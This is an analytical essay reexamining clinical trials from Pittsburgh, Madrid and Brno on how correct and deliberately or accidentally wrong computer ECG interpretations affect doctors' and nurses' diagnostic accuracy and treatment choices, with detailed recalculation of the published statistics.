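When the computer was wrong, residents who saw its statement gave the same wrong answer about twice as often as residents who did not, an increase of 33.1 points. This effect is much less doubtful than the harm, because the increase would be well above zero even if its margin of error were twice as wide as the margin for the harm.

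Residents made the same error as the computer in 34.6% of cases without having seen its statement, presumably because the features that led the software to the error also misled them. The statement therefore accounts for only about half of the 67.7% agreement in the aided readings, which would overstate the computer's effect if taken alone.

Residents working alone avoided the machine's mistake in 65.4% of cases (100 − 34.6). Assuming that seeing the computer's wrong statement never prevented this mistake, it led residents to make the mistake in just over half of those cases (33.1 of the 65.4 percentage points).

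In Madrid, the tracings that the computer misread were also harder for doctors. In Pittsburgh, residents reading without the computer's statement did slightly better where the computer was wrong (56.7%) than where it was right (53.1%). This small difference may be due to chance, but it does not suggest that the computer's errors were concentrated on findings that were difficult for residents.

The aided readings alone would also have been misleading about harm. Residents were 68.1% accurate when the computer's statement was correct and 48.3% accurate when it was wrong, a gap of 19.8 points. Wrong statements lowered accuracy by only 8.4 points compared with unaided reading, so treating the whole gap as harm would more than double the estimate. The rest of the gap was the 15.0 points that correct statements added, less 3.6 points because the findings the computer misread were easier for unaided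 residents.

### Correct answers that also agree with the error

When residents saw an incorrect computer interpretation, they were correct 48.3% of the time and agreed with the error 67.7% of the time. These figures add up to 116%, which looks like an arithmetical mistake, because the total could not exceed 100% if every reading had to be correct, in agreement with the error, or wrong in some other way.

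The unaided figures show the same problem. They add up to 91.3%, which leaves at most 8.7% for other mistakes if the categories are exclusive. Agreement with the error then rose by 33.1 points while accuracy fell by only 8.4. The remaining 24.7 points would have to come from other mistakes, but there were too few of those.

The most likely explanation is that the two measures count different things. Accuracy is the percentage of findings that readers got right, while agreement measures how often they accepted the computer's wrong statement. A reader can accept that statement and still be right about something else on the same tracing. If both percentages refer to the same set of readings, at least 16% of the aided readings must have been counted both as correct and as agreeing with the error.

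In an invented example of how this can happen, the reference diagnosis is atrial fibrillation with left axis deviation, but the computer prints "atrial fibrillation, left axis deviation, inferior infarct", adding an infarct that is false.

| Reader's answer | Reference findings named | Agrees with the false infarct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided: "atrial fibrillation" | 1 of 2 | no |
| Aided: copies the whole statement | 2 of 2 | yes |
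| Aided: "atrial fibrillation, inferior infarct" | 1 of 2 | yes |

A score that counts only the findings in the reference diagnosis does not fall when a reader adds a false one. A reader who copies a printout that lists every reference finding and a false infarct gets a perfect score. Copying can even raise the score if the printout includes a correct finding that the reader would have missed.

If the Pittsburgh scoring worked in roughly this way, the estimated harm of 8.4 points mainly covers cases in which a wrong computer statement led physicians to replace or miss a true finding. Adding a false finding would show up in the agreement figure but hardly affect accuracy. The two figures are therefore better treated as complementary than as competing estimates of one effect. They also cannot be used in the equation linking harm to agreement, because it holds only when each tracing has a single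 diagnosis.

### Findings in neither group

The results for unaided readings are also odd. Residents who saw no computer statement got 53.1% of findings right where the computer was right and 56.7% where it was wrong, but only 48.9% of all findings. The average across two groups must lie between the averages for each, so if the percentages are simple proportions of findings, some findings must belong to neither group, and residents must have done worse on those.

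The leftover group must make up at least about 8% of the total to pull the average down to 48.9%, even if residents missed every finding in it. If they got 30% of those findings right, the group would have to make up at least 18%, and if they got 40% right, at least 32%. The leftover group is therefore unlikely to consist of just one or two odd findings.

The obvious candidates are findings that the computer left out of its report. A statement that correctly reports atrial fibrillation but omits a subtle old infarct is neither plainly right nor plainly wrong about the infarct. Such findings could well be hard for residents too, which would explain the low score. Alternatively, the division may have been by whole reports, with those that mixed right and wrong statements falling outside both groups. Those reports would tend to be for complicated tracings, which would also have lower scores.

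The statistical method might also explain the mismatch. Tsai and colleagues cite a textbook on generalized linear models, which estimate percentages while allowing for other influences, and a chapter on differences between proportions. If they used a separate model for each line of the results, the percentages need not average out exactly. But such an adjustment usually changes a figure only a little, and the overall baseline is more than four points below the lower of the other two.

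If the leftover findings are the ones the computer omitted, they matter because errors of omission would occur there. A resident who sees a printed list of diagnoses may stop looking once each item on it is accounted for. The published percentages don't show whether this happened, because a modest change in the assumed shares of correct, wrong and omitted findings changes the answer. If the computer was right about 60% of the findings, wrong about 15% and omitted 25%, the overall figures imply that accuracy on the omitted findings fell from about 34% to 29% when residents saw the statement. If the shares were instead 50%, 15% and 35%, accuracy on the omitted findings hardly changed, going from 39.6% to 40.3%. Any break-even share calculated from only the correct and wrong findings leaves out the possible harm from omissions.

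## The Madrid trial, tracing by tracing

The Pittsburgh trial left it uncertain whether wrong computer statements reduce accuracy. The trial by Martínez Losas and colleagues at the Hospital Clínico San Carlos in Madrid gave a clearer answer. Its 123 physicians interpreted 12 tracings, and a randomly chosen group also saw the computer's original statements. Two cardiologists judged six of these statements wrong, and all six errors were the computer's own.

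Correct statements raised accuracy by 8.1 points, from 54.7% to 62.8%. Wrong statements lowered it by 14.7 points, from 35.8% to 21.1%. Treating every reading as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 21 points for this drop. The true interval is somewhat wider because each physician supplied six of the readings, but it would have to be more than twice as wide to include zero. Over all 12 tracings, physicians who saw statements were slightly less accurate than those who did not (42.0% against 45.3%), a result that depends on half of the statements being wrong.

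The participants were probably not very experienced. In *Reconocimiento de patrones electrocardiográficos patológicos en pacientes asintomáticos por médicos no cardiólogos* (2016), Gómez Polo, Higueras Nafria and colleagues tested 163 physicians at the start of a similar course, and 112 of them were residents, with a median age of 27.

### Accuracy on each tracing

| Tracing | No statement (67 physicians) | Statement shown (56 physicians) | Change in points |
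|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine correct** | | | |
| Atrial flutter (the atria beat very fast but regularly) | 74.6% | 76.8% | +2.2 |
| Complete heart block (no impulse from the atria reaches the ventricles) | 46.3% | 82.1% | +35.8 |
| Malfunctioning dual-chamber pacemaker | 0% | 1.8% | +1.8 |
| Acute infarct, front and side walls | 74.6% | 83.9% | +9.3 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 59.7% | 55.4% | −4.3 |
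| Acute infarct, lower and side walls | 73.1% | 76.8% | +3.7 |
| **Machine wrong** | | | |
| Accessory pathway (an extra electrical connection between atria and ventricles) | 52.2% | 32.1% | −20.1 |
| Normally functioning dual-chamber pacemaker | 3.0% | 1.8% | −1.2 |
| Brugada pattern (a sign of an inherited risk of sudden death) | 47.8% | 19.6% | −28.2 |
| 2:1 heart block (every second impulse from the atria fails to get through) | 3.0% | 0% | −3.0 |
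| Pericarditis | 32.8% | 16.1% | −16.7 |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast, dangerous rhythm that starts in the ventricles) | 76.1% | 57.1% | −19.0 |

About three quarters of the benefit from correct statements came from one tracing, complete heart block. The six changes in the upper half of the table add up to 48.5 points, and this tracing accounts for 35.8 of them. On the other five tracings, correct statements raised accuracy by an average of only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance.

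Fewer than half of the physicians recognised the heart block unaided, so a correct computer reading had a lot of room to help. About three quarters recognised the flutter and the two infarcts unaided, which left less to gain. The heart block is also fairly easy to check once someone has named it, because the P waves and QRS complexes have independent rhythms. This fits the idea from the Minnesota trial that the computer's report works partly as a reminder.

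The computer may have read this tracing correctly by luck. In a later study at the same hospital, *Comparación entre los algoritmos de diagnóstico computacional electrocardiográficos y la evaluación*, García-Arribas, González Maniega and colleagues (2018) compared computer statements with expert readings for 250 consecutive patients. The software detected only 40% of significant slow rhythms, the group to which complete heart block usually belongs, although the study included only about ten such rhythms.

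Only one of the 56 physicians scored full marks on the malfunctioning pacemaker, even though the cardiologists judged the machine's statement correct and copying it should have been enough. Perhaps the physicians did not believe the statement. At Cedars-Sinai, Chiu and colleagues found that physicians deleted "suspect unspecified pacemaker failure" from 90.3% of the reports in which the software had printed it. Or perhaps the statement was correct but less specific than the answer that earned full marks.

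### Harm on four of the six misread tracings

The accessory pathway, Brugada pattern, pericarditis and ventricular tachycardia tracings each lost between 17 and 28 points, and together they account for 95% of the total harm. Even without the Brugada tracing, where the fall was largest, the average harm on the other five would be 12 points.

The four tracings also offer some evidence on whether an error does more harm on an easy tracing or a hard one. Unaided accuracy ranged from 32.8% for pericarditis to 76.1% for ventricular tachycardia, and the machine's errors lowered it by similar amounts, 16.7 and 19.0 points. Those losses equal about half of the physicians who would have been right alone for pericarditis, but a quarter for ventricular tachycardia. Physicians may have been better able to reject the machine's error when the correct diagnosis was plainer. Four tracings are too few to establish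 this, and some of the errors may have been more believable than others. The published results list the diagnoses that the machine missed but not what it printed instead, and they don't report how many physicians agreed with its errors.

The average scores do allow an estimate of how wrong the physicians' answers were. Martínez Losas, Higueras Nafría and colleagues gave one point for a partly correct answer in an earlier trial with the same format, *La información clínica mejora la precisión diagnóstica al interpretar un electrocardiograma* (2015). If they did the same here, the averages imply that partly correct readings of the misread tracings fell from 15.4% when physicians read unaided to 13.3% when they saw the machine's wrong statement, while completely wrong readings rose from 48.8% to 65.6%. On average, therefore, the fall in correct diagnoses did not lead to more partly correct answers.

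### Scores too low to fall

Of the 67 unaided physicians, only two correctly read the normally functioning pacemaker, and only two correctly read the 2:1 heart block. A wrong computer reading could therefore lower accuracy on either tracing by at most 3 percentage points, so the small changes in the table are not evidence that physicians resisted the computer's errors.

These two tracings also lower the mean harm, which was 14.7 points across all six misread tracings and 21.0 points across the other four. About half of the physicians could read those four unaided, while almost nobody could read these two.

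Strict marking may partly explain the low pacemaker scores, as physicians may have had to name the pacemaker's type or mode as well as identify it. *Interpretación del ECG por el personal de enfermería* (Taibo Urquia, Higueras Nafria and colleagues, 2014) reports that 32.7% of physicians on an earlier course at the same hospital correctly identified a normal pacemaker before any teaching.

One of the p-values suggests that the wrong statement did affect readings of the pacemaker tracing. Martínez Losas and colleagues give p = 0.003 for the difference between 3.0% and 1.8%, which is two physicians in one group and one in the other. No sensible test of those percentages could give so small a value. A test of the scores from 0 to 2 might, if the machine's statement led many physicians to score 0 when they would otherwise have scored 1 for recognising some kind of pacemaker. *The most common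 errors in automatic ECG interpretation* shows a software error that could have this effect, in which the machine labelled a paced rhythm as left bundle branch block with a suspected left atrial rhythm.

The same explanation would fit the infarct of the front and side walls, where the published p-value is 0.001 but the percentages alone give about 0.2. Two other p-values appear to have been swapped. The average score on the correctly read tracings differed by 0.80 points (8.60 and 7.80 out of 12), with p = 0.001, while the average on the misread tracings differed by 1.89 points (3.33 and 5.22), with p = 0.050. The second p-value could be right only if most physicians had scored close to either 0 or 12 on the misread tracings, which is impossible because there were two of the six that almost nobody got right.

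### What the odds ratios mean

Martínez Losas and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 2.09 for correct statements (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 2.87) and 0.33 for wrong ones (0.23 to 0.47). The odds of a correct answer are the number of correct answers divided by the number of incorrect ones. At an accuracy of 54.7%, the odds are 54.7 ÷ 45.3 = 1.21, or 1.21 correct answers for every incorrect one. At 62.8% they are 1.69, so:

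Odds ratio = 1.69 ÷ 1.21 = 1.40

The same calculation for the misread tracings gives 0.48. Both results are closer to 1 (no effect) than the published figures are. In their journal letter on the trial, *The Influence of Computerized Interpretation of an Electrocardiogram Reading*, Martínez-Losas, Higueras and colleagues (2016) say they adjusted the figure of 2.09 for the physicians' age and the number of ECGs each physician read per week.

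*Making apples from oranges* points out that this kind of adjustment changes an odds ratio even in a perfect randomised trial. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) gives an example with two groups of patients. In the first group, 9 of 10 treated patients and 5 of 10 untreated patients die. In the second, 5 of 10 treated patients and 1 of 10 untreated patients die. The odds ratio is 9 in each group but 5.4 when the groups are combined (14 of 20 treated and 6 of 20 untreated patients die). The difference in death rates is 40 percentage points in each group and in the combined data.

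The Madrid tracings varied in difficulty much as those two groups of patients varied in risk. Comparing physicians within each tracing and then combining the six results gives odds ratios of about 1.60 for correct statements and 0.37 for wrong ones. The 0.37 is close to the published 0.33. The 1.60 is still well below the published 2.09, though inside its confidence interval, and differences in age and experience would have to explain the rest of the gap. A chance imbalance in skill between the two groups of physicians is an unlikely explanation, because adjusting for it would move both odds ratios in the same direction, whereas the published odds ratio is higher than the raw one for correct statements and lower for wrong ones.

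An odds ratio of 2.09 also makes the effect sound larger than it was. Physicians with correct statements were right about 15% more often, not twice as often. In the 2015 trial, a few words about the patient's condition raised the average from 6.11 to 8.39 correct answers out of 12, or 19 percentage points. That is more than double the benefit of correct computer statements, although the odds ratio was only slightly higher, at 2.45. The comparison is rough because about 29% of the participants in the 2015 trial were not physicians.

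### The same test with nurses

In *La interpretación computarizada del electrocardiograma*, Martínez Losas, Higueras Nafría and colleagues (2016) reported a parallel trial with 125 nurses, 69 without computer statements and 56 with them. The 12 diagnoses were the same, and presumably the tracings were too. The odds ratios were 3.17 for correct statements (2.29 to 4.39) and 0.29 for wrong ones (0.17 to 0.48). Both are further from 1 than the physicians' figures, which suggests that correct statements helped the nurses more than the physicians and that wrong ones harmed them more, though the percentages support only the first conclusion.

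| Tracing | No statement (69 nurses) | Statement shown (56 nurses) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine correct** | | | |
| Atrial flutter | 72.5% | 94.6% | +22.1 |
| Complete heart block | 26.1% | 64.3% | +38.2 |
| Malfunctioning dual-chamber pacemaker | 4.3% | 5.4% | +1.1 |
| Acute infarct, front and side walls | 40.6% | 48.2% | +7.6 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 14.5% | 19.6% | +5.1 |
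| Acute infarct, lower and side walls | 27.5% | 50.0% | +22.5 |
| **Machine wrong** | | | |
| Accessory pathway | 11.6% | 0% | −11.6 |
| Normally functioning dual-chamber pacemaker | 1.4% | 0% | −1.4 |
| Brugada pattern | 4.3% | 3.6% | −0.7 |
| 2:1 heart block | 1.4% | 0% | −1.4 |
| Pericarditis (figures probably wrong) | 32.8% | 16.1% | −16.7 |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 44.9% | 37.5% | −7.4 |

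Correct statements raised the nurses' accuracy from 30.9% to 47.0%, a gain of 16.1 points, about twice the physicians'. Accuracy again improved most on the complete heart block tracing, but that tracing accounted for only 40% of the total gain. The nurses' low starting accuracy on it seems typical, since 23.5% of the 195 nurses tested in *Interpretación electrocardiográfica y reconocimiento de patrones de enfermedades graves y curso asintomático* (Gómez Polo, Higueras Nafria and colleagues, 2016) recognised a complete heart block.

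Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, found a smaller difference between the professions. Accuracy rose by 16.2% for nurses and 13.2% for physicians. Practice may have contributed to both gains, because the aided reading always came second.

Nurses and physicians recognised atrial flutter about equally often without help. With the correct statement in view, 94.6% of the nurses recognised it, compared with 76.8% of the physicians. Some physicians may have overruled a correct statement that nearly all of the nurses accepted. For each infarct, however, about half of the nurses did not give the correct diagnosis even with a correct statement beside the tracing.

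The pericarditis figures for the nurses are identical to the physicians', including the p-value of 0.096, and somebody probably copied them by mistake. 22 of the 67 physicians is 32.8%, but no whole number of the 69 nurses gives that percentage. It is also too high for the nurses' average score of 1.88 out of 12 on the misread tracings, because if 32.8% had been right about pericarditis, fully correct answers alone would have brought the average to 1.93. The true figure was at most about 30% and may have been much lower, since Taibo Urquia and colleagues found that only 11.1% of nurses recognised pericarditis even after a 20-hour course.

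On the other five misread tracings, the nurses' accuracy fell 4.5 points, from 12.7% to 8.2%, while the physicians' fell 14.3 points. The nurses had far fewer correct answers to lose, since they scored below 12% unaided on four of the five tracings. The two groups lost similar shares of their correct answers, 35% for the nurses and 39% for the physicians.

The nurses' odds ratio of 0.29 for wrong statements is therefore questionable. Comparing the groups within each of the five usable tracings gives about 0.51, which is outside the published interval. The ratio could fall to 0.29 only if the true pericarditis figures showed a very large fall or the adjustment had a very large effect. The nurses' average score on all six misread tracings fell from 1.88 to 1.26 (p = 0.059), which is weaker evidence of harm than the odds ratio suggests.

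## The Brno experiment, with half the statements deliberately wrong

Few physicians in Madrid read two of the machine's misread tracings correctly even without its reading, so a wrong reading could hardly lower their accuracy. Researchers who write the wrong statements themselves can choose which tracings carry them. Novotny and colleagues did this at the University Hospital in Brno, in the Czech Republic, in what appears to be the largest ECG experiment with planted errors. Thirty physicians read the same 100 tracings in three rounds, which produced 9,000 readings. In one round the tracings carried no statement, and in another each carried a single statement, half of them deliberately wrong. In the remaining round the physicians chose from four diagnoses, which tested a different way of presenting the computer's advice.

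### Readers, tracings and rounds

All 30 readers were fellows (physicians in specialist training), on average in their third year. Fifteen were training in cardiology and 15 in haematology, oncology, gastroenterology or general internal medicine. The cardiology fellows had an average of 36 months' experience, and the others had 28. Both groups regularly worked in the hospital's emergency department, where they had to interpret ECGs.

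The 100 tracings came from real patients. They included 12 with atrial fibrillation or flutter, 11 with a block between the atria and the ventricles, 10 with an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the threat of one), 8 with a paced rhythm and 11 that were normal. Twenty-three of the tracings showed life-threatening conditions. The fellows read them on paper in batches of 20, with no time limit, no reference books and no information about the patient. Unlike readers of the Minnesota vignettes, they could therefore check a doubtful statement only against the tracing.

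Half of the fellows began with the unaided round and half with the single-statement round, to balance the effect of practice. If fellows who saw the statements first still remembered them in the unaided round four weeks later, both the harm and the benefit of the statements would look smaller than they were. Novotny and colleagues do not report results for the two halves separately, but most fellows probably remembered few of the statements after 100 tracings and a month's gap.

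Novotny and colleagues do not list the false diagnoses or explain how they chose them, which is a more serious gap. Far more readers would accept a planted "atrial flutter" on a tracing of atrial fibrillation than a planted "normal ECG" on an obvious infarct. Without the list, it is unclear whether the experiment mostly tested resistance to plausible errors or to obvious ones, which are much easier to reject.

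### Four grades of answer

The two cardiologists who graded the answers counted one as almost correct if it gave the essential diagnosis but left out minor details. On one tracing the full answer was "atrial-triggered ventricular pacing", meaning the pacemaker senses each atrial beat and then stimulates the ventricles. They graded "ventricular pacing" as almost correct, "atrial pacing" as incorrect, and "pacemaker dysfunction" as dangerously incorrect, presumably because doctors might then adjust or replace a working pacemaker.

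The most serious grade therefore covers false alarms as well as missed emergencies. On another tracing, which showed an accessory pathway, the dangerously incorrect answer was a recent infarct of the lower wall. Novotny and colleagues note that such mistakes would endanger some patients but not all.

An earlier study gives an idea of how often fellows made these mistakes without a computer statement. *Data analysis of diagnostic accuracies in 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2015) reported 2,900 unaided readings by 15 cardiology fellows and 14 others. As in the later experiment, they read 100 tracings in 12 diagnostic classes. These are probably most of the later experiment's unaided readings, though neither paper confirms it.

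| Grade, unaided readings (2015) | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.9% | 35.9% |
| Almost correct | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Incorrect | 19.7% | 28.7% |
| Dangerously incorrect | 10.2% | 16.3% |

Novotny and colleagues published only box plots of the grades for the readings with statements, so it is hard to say how many extra dangerous mistakes the wrong statements caused. The accuracy figures below count only answers that received the top grade.

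### Agreement with correct and wrong statements

In the single-statement round, cardiology fellows agreed with 89.6% of the correct statements and 30.7% of the wrong ones. The other fellows agreed with 87.5% of the correct statements and 42.3% of the wrong ones. Both groups evidently checked the statements against the tracings, because fellows who confirmed statements without looking at the tracings would have accepted correct and wrong ones equally often.

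The specialties differed by 11.6 percentage points in how often they agreed with wrong statements, but this difference may be due to chance (p = 0.13). Each group's 750 readings with wrong statements came from only 15 fellows, so Novotny and colleagues used a test that ranks the fellows by their individual rates. The p-value corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 27 points, so the results are consistent with no difference and also with a large one.

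Novotny and colleagues attribute the influence of a single statement to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion. Another possibility is that many fellows were unsure and treated the statement as evidence, which would have been reasonable. Copying all 100 statements without looking at the tracings would have given 50% fully correct answers. In the 2015 study, the fellows outside cardiology reached only 35.9% on their own, and even the cardiology fellows fell just short of 50%. An anchored reader and one who sensibly defers when in doubt would both confirm the statement, so agreement rates cannot distinguish between them.

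### What the odds ratios compare

Overall accuracy was higher in the single-statement round than in the unaided round (p < 0.001), although half of the statements were wrong. To separate the effects of correct and wrong statements, Novotny and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of a correct answer. They report an odds ratio of 10.87 for a correct statement (95% confidence interval 9.06 to 13.09) and 1.40 for no statement (1.23 to 1.60).

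The second figure apparently uses a wrong statement as the reference, although the reference would normally be no statement. A regression of this kind leaves out one condition and compares the rest with it. The conditions in the published table are no statement, a correct statement and several statements, which leaves out a wrong statement. The odds of a correct answer were therefore 1.40 times as high with no statement as with a wrong one.

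The figure of 10.87 also compares a correct statement with a wrong one, so it combines the benefit of the correct statement with the harm of the wrong one. Dividing it by 1.40 gives about 7.8 for a correct statement compared with no statement.

Odds are hard to picture, and the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, recommends converting them to probabilities before interpreting them. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. If fellows were right in 50% of their unaided readings, their odds were 1, and a wrong statement changed them as follows:

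Odds with a wrong statement = 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.71

Accuracy with a wrong statement = 0.71 ÷ 1.71 = about 42%

Harm = 50 − 42 = about 8 points

With the same starting point, a correct statement would raise accuracy to about 89%, a benefit of 39 points.

These conversions are approximate. They assume an unaided accuracy of 50%, although the harm stays between about 6.5 and 8.5 points for any unaided accuracy from 30% to 70%. The regression also adjusts for specialty, experience and the fellows' confidence in each answer. Adjusting for confidence is questionable because the statements themselves affected it, but that effect was too small to have altered the result much.

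The confidence interval, which puts the harm between about 5 and 12 points, is a bigger concern. It is about as narrow as it would be if all the readings were independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. A separate analysis gives better evidence that the harm was real. Novotny and colleagues compared each fellow's results with the same fellow's unaided results and found that wrong statements lowered accuracy significantly in both groups.

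### The drops of 43 and 59 points

A year later, Bond and colleagues reanalysed the 9,000 readings and reported much larger drops in accuracy, of 43.20% for cardiology fellows and 58.95% for the others. They do not state in their abstract which condition they used as the baseline.

The baseline for the fellows outside cardiology, who lost 59 correct answers in every 100, cannot have been unaided reading. A wrong statement misleads only readers who accept it, and these fellows accepted 42.3% of the wrong statements, too few to explain a loss that large. If their unaided accuracy was anywhere near the 35.9% from the 2015 study, they also had fewer than 59 correct answers in every 100 to lose.

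The missing figures appear in the summary of *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, an April 2018 conference talk about the same experiment. Cardiology fellows were right in 84.86% of readings with a correct statement and 41.66% of those with a wrong one. The other fellows were right in 86.38% and 27.43%, respectively. The differences are exactly 43.20 and 58.95, so the published drops are in percentage points and compare readings with a correct statement to readings with a wrong one.

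Harm accounts for less than half of this gap, as in the invented pericarditis example. The breakdown below uses the unaided accuracy from the 2015 study as a baseline.

| | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a correct statement | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy with no statement (2015) | 48.9% | 35.9% |
| Accuracy with a wrong statement | 41.7% | 27.4% |
| Benefit, in points | 36.0 | 50.5 |
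| Harm, in points | 7.2 | 8.5 |

By this estimate, harm makes up about a sixth of the 43-point drop and a seventh of the 59-point drop. The rest is benefit.

The baseline comes from a different paper, but it can be checked against the regression. Accuracy with a wrong statement averaged 34.5% across the two groups. Multiplying the odds of a correct reading by the regression's odds ratio of 1.40 gives an unaided accuracy of 42.5%, and the average of the two groups in 2015 was 42.4%. The group averages also give an odds ratio of 11.3 for correct compared with wrong statements, close to the published 10.87. This agreement would be unlikely if wrong statements were not the reference category, or if the unaided readings in the two papers differed much.

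As in Madrid, the odds ratio, here 11, makes the effect sound larger than it was. Fellows interpreted ECGs correctly about 2.5 times as often when the computer's statement was correct as when it was wrong.

Cardiology fellows agreed with 89.6% of the correct statements but gave correct answers in only 84.9% of those readings. These published figures are inconsistent, because agreeing with a correct statement should count as a correct answer. The agreement rates may be medians and the accuracies means, or the graders may not have given full marks for every confirmed statement. Differences of a few percentage points between these figures are therefore weak evidence.

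### Which tracings carried the wrong statements

The estimate of harm has another weakness, because unaided accuracy was measured on all 100 tracings, while each fellow saw wrong statements on only 50. Novotny and colleagues do not say whether all the fellows saw wrong statements on the same 50. If they did, the experiment lacked the main advantage of planting errors, which is that correct and wrong statements can be compared on the same tracing.

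The two halves might then have differed in difficulty by chance. In Madrid, unaided accuracy ranged from 0% to 76% across the 12 tracings. If the Brno tracings varied as much, a random division would often make unaided accuracy about 6 points lower on one half than on the other. Accuracy on the harder half would be 3 points below the average for all 100, so the true harm could easily be 3 points smaller or larger than the table suggests. The harm among cardiology fellows would disappear only if the halves differed by about 14 points, which is unlikely if Novotny and colleagues divided the tracings at random.

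A harm of 7 or 8 points is similar to the 8.4 points in Pittsburgh and about half of the 14.7 points in Madrid. The wrong statements in Pittsburgh and Madrid were the machine's own errors, so the planted errors in Brno were no more harmful than real ones. They may have been easier to reject than mistakes that real software makes for a reason. The Brno fellows also had more opportunity to become suspicious, because they each saw about 50 wrong statements, while the Madrid physicians saw six. But the readers, the tracings and the marking also differed, and any of these could explain a gap of this size.

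The larger number has been quoted more widely than the smaller one. Ulster University's *ICS5 Computational Cardiology Impacting on Medical Devices, Safer Drug Trials*, a report on the practical effects of research at the university where Bond works, gives a fall in doctors' accuracy from 86.38% to 27.43% "when the algorithm provides unreliable advice". The 86.38% is the doctors' accuracy with the right answer printed on the page, but readers of that sentence would naturally take it as their normal accuracy. According to the same report, a working group on a technical standard for algorithmic bias has cited the research.

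### Almost correct answers

The two rounds also asked for answers in different ways, which complicates the benefit of 36 to 50 points. In the unaided round, a fellow who wrote "ventricular pacing" for the pacemaker tracing got the second grade. In the single-statement round, the same fellow could confirm a printed "atrial-triggered ventricular pacing" and get the top grade. The statement would have supplied a detail that the fellow had left out, perhaps only because it seemed unimportant.

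Such cases could account for a good part of the benefit. In 2015, cardiology fellows gave a correct or almost correct answer in 70.1% of unaided readings, and the others did so in 55.0%. With a correct statement, 84.9% of the fellows' answers and 86.4% of the others' were fully correct, so at least that many were correct or almost correct. If both grades count as right, the benefit is between 15 and 30 points for cardiology fellows and between 31 and 45 points for the others. That is still substantial, especially outside cardiology, but the lower figure for cardiology fellows is less than half of the 36 points in the table.

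The form of the answer matters less for wrong statements, but strict scoring could miss some harm. If a fellow who would have written "ventricular pacing" instead accepts a false "atrial fibrillation", the patient loses a useful diagnosis, but strict accuracy doesn't change because neither answer is fully correct. About a fifth of unaided readings in both groups were almost correct, so many readings could have become worse in this way without lowering strict accuracy.

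Cardiology fellows accepted 30.7% of the wrong statements, but their strict accuracy fell by only about 7 points. Most of the accepted errors must therefore have replaced answers that would not have earned the top grade anyway. Some of those answers would have been the same error as the statement, or a different error just as serious. Others would have been almost correct, but the published percentages do not show how many.

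### Were the less specialised fellows more easily misled?

Bond and colleagues conclude that automation bias affects less expert physicians more. The drop in accuracy from correct to wrong statements was almost 16 points larger among the fellows outside cardiology, but about 14.5 of those points came from correct statements helping them more, and only about 1 from wrong statements harming them more.

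Cardiology fellows led the other group by 13 points when reading unaided. With a correct statement, the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.801). With a wrong statement, the cardiology fellows led by 14 points, almost the same gap as in unaided reading. By this measure, wrong statements harmed both groups about equally.

There is still a case for Bond and colleagues' conclusion. The fellows outside cardiology had fewer correct answers to begin with, so a similar loss in points was a larger share of their correct answers, about 24% compared with about 15% for the cardiology fellows. The fellows outside cardiology also accepted more of the wrong statements, though that difference could be due to chance. The comparison is also narrow, because both groups were in their third year of training and differed by eight months of experience and in their chosen speciality. Fully trained cardiologists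 might resist wrong statements much better than either group, but Novotny and colleagues did not have the staff to test them.

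## Effects on treatment choice and on confidence

The Brno fellows only had to name a diagnosis and say how sure they were of it. A patient's outcome depends on the treatment the doctor chooses, and a computer statement might affect that choice even if it doesn't change the doctor's diagnosis.

### A false statement of ischaemia

Southern and Arnsten tested this in the single-tracing experiment, *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*. They gave 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine a short case and asked them to interpret the patient's ECG and choose a treatment. Some residents saw a false computer statement of acute ischaemia on the printout, and the others saw no computer statement. The published summary does not make clear whether the software made this error or the researchers planted it. Real software does make such errors, as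 *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* shows.

Residents who saw the false statement and those who saw no statement did not differ significantly in how they read the ECG (p = 0.62). But 30% of those who saw the statement recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart muscle, compared with 10% of those who did not (p = 0.01). Among residents who read the tracing as diagnostic of ischaemia, 54% of those who saw the statement recommended revascularisation, compared with 25% of those who did not (p = 0.048).

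A test that scored only the readings would have found no harm here. Southern and Arnsten conclude that such tests underestimate the effect of computer errors on clinical decisions.

### How treatment can change when the reading does not

A computer reading can change a doctor's treatment recommendation without changing the doctor's own reading, because the two can require different levels of confidence. Suppose that residents write "ischaemia" when they think it more likely than not, but recommend an invasive procedure such as revascularisation only when they are at least 80% sure. A resident who thinks ischaemia 60% likely has odds of 1.5 to 1. If the computer reports ischaemia and the resident treats that as tripling the odds, they rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. The resident's reading is still "ischaemia", but the resident now recommends the procedure. A resident who started at 20% would move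 to 43% and change neither answer. Only residents who started between 25% and 50% would change their reading, and there may not be many of them.

Physicians can reasonably give some weight to a second opinion, but tripling the odds may be too much when both opinions come from the same tracing. In Pittsburgh, residents working alone made the same error as the computer about a third of the time, so agreement between a resident and the computer is weaker evidence of a correct reading than it seems.

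Some residents may also have recommended the procedure as a precaution, even though they did not believe the computer's reading. If the patient turned out to be having a heart attack, the record would show that the computer had reported one. The junior doctor who told Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues of being terrified by a printed "STEMI" could not see a STEMI on the tracing either.

The published percentages suggest that a few residents recommended revascularisation although they had not read the tracing as diagnostic of ischaemia. Among unaided residents, a quarter of those who read ischaemia recommended revascularisation. Only 10% of the whole unaided group did so, so at most about 40% of the group can have read ischaemia. If the share among residents with the statement was within 5 points of 40%, those who read ischaemia account for 19 to 24 of the 30 percentage points. The other 6 to 11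 points would be residents who did not read ischaemia but perhaps thought it possible.

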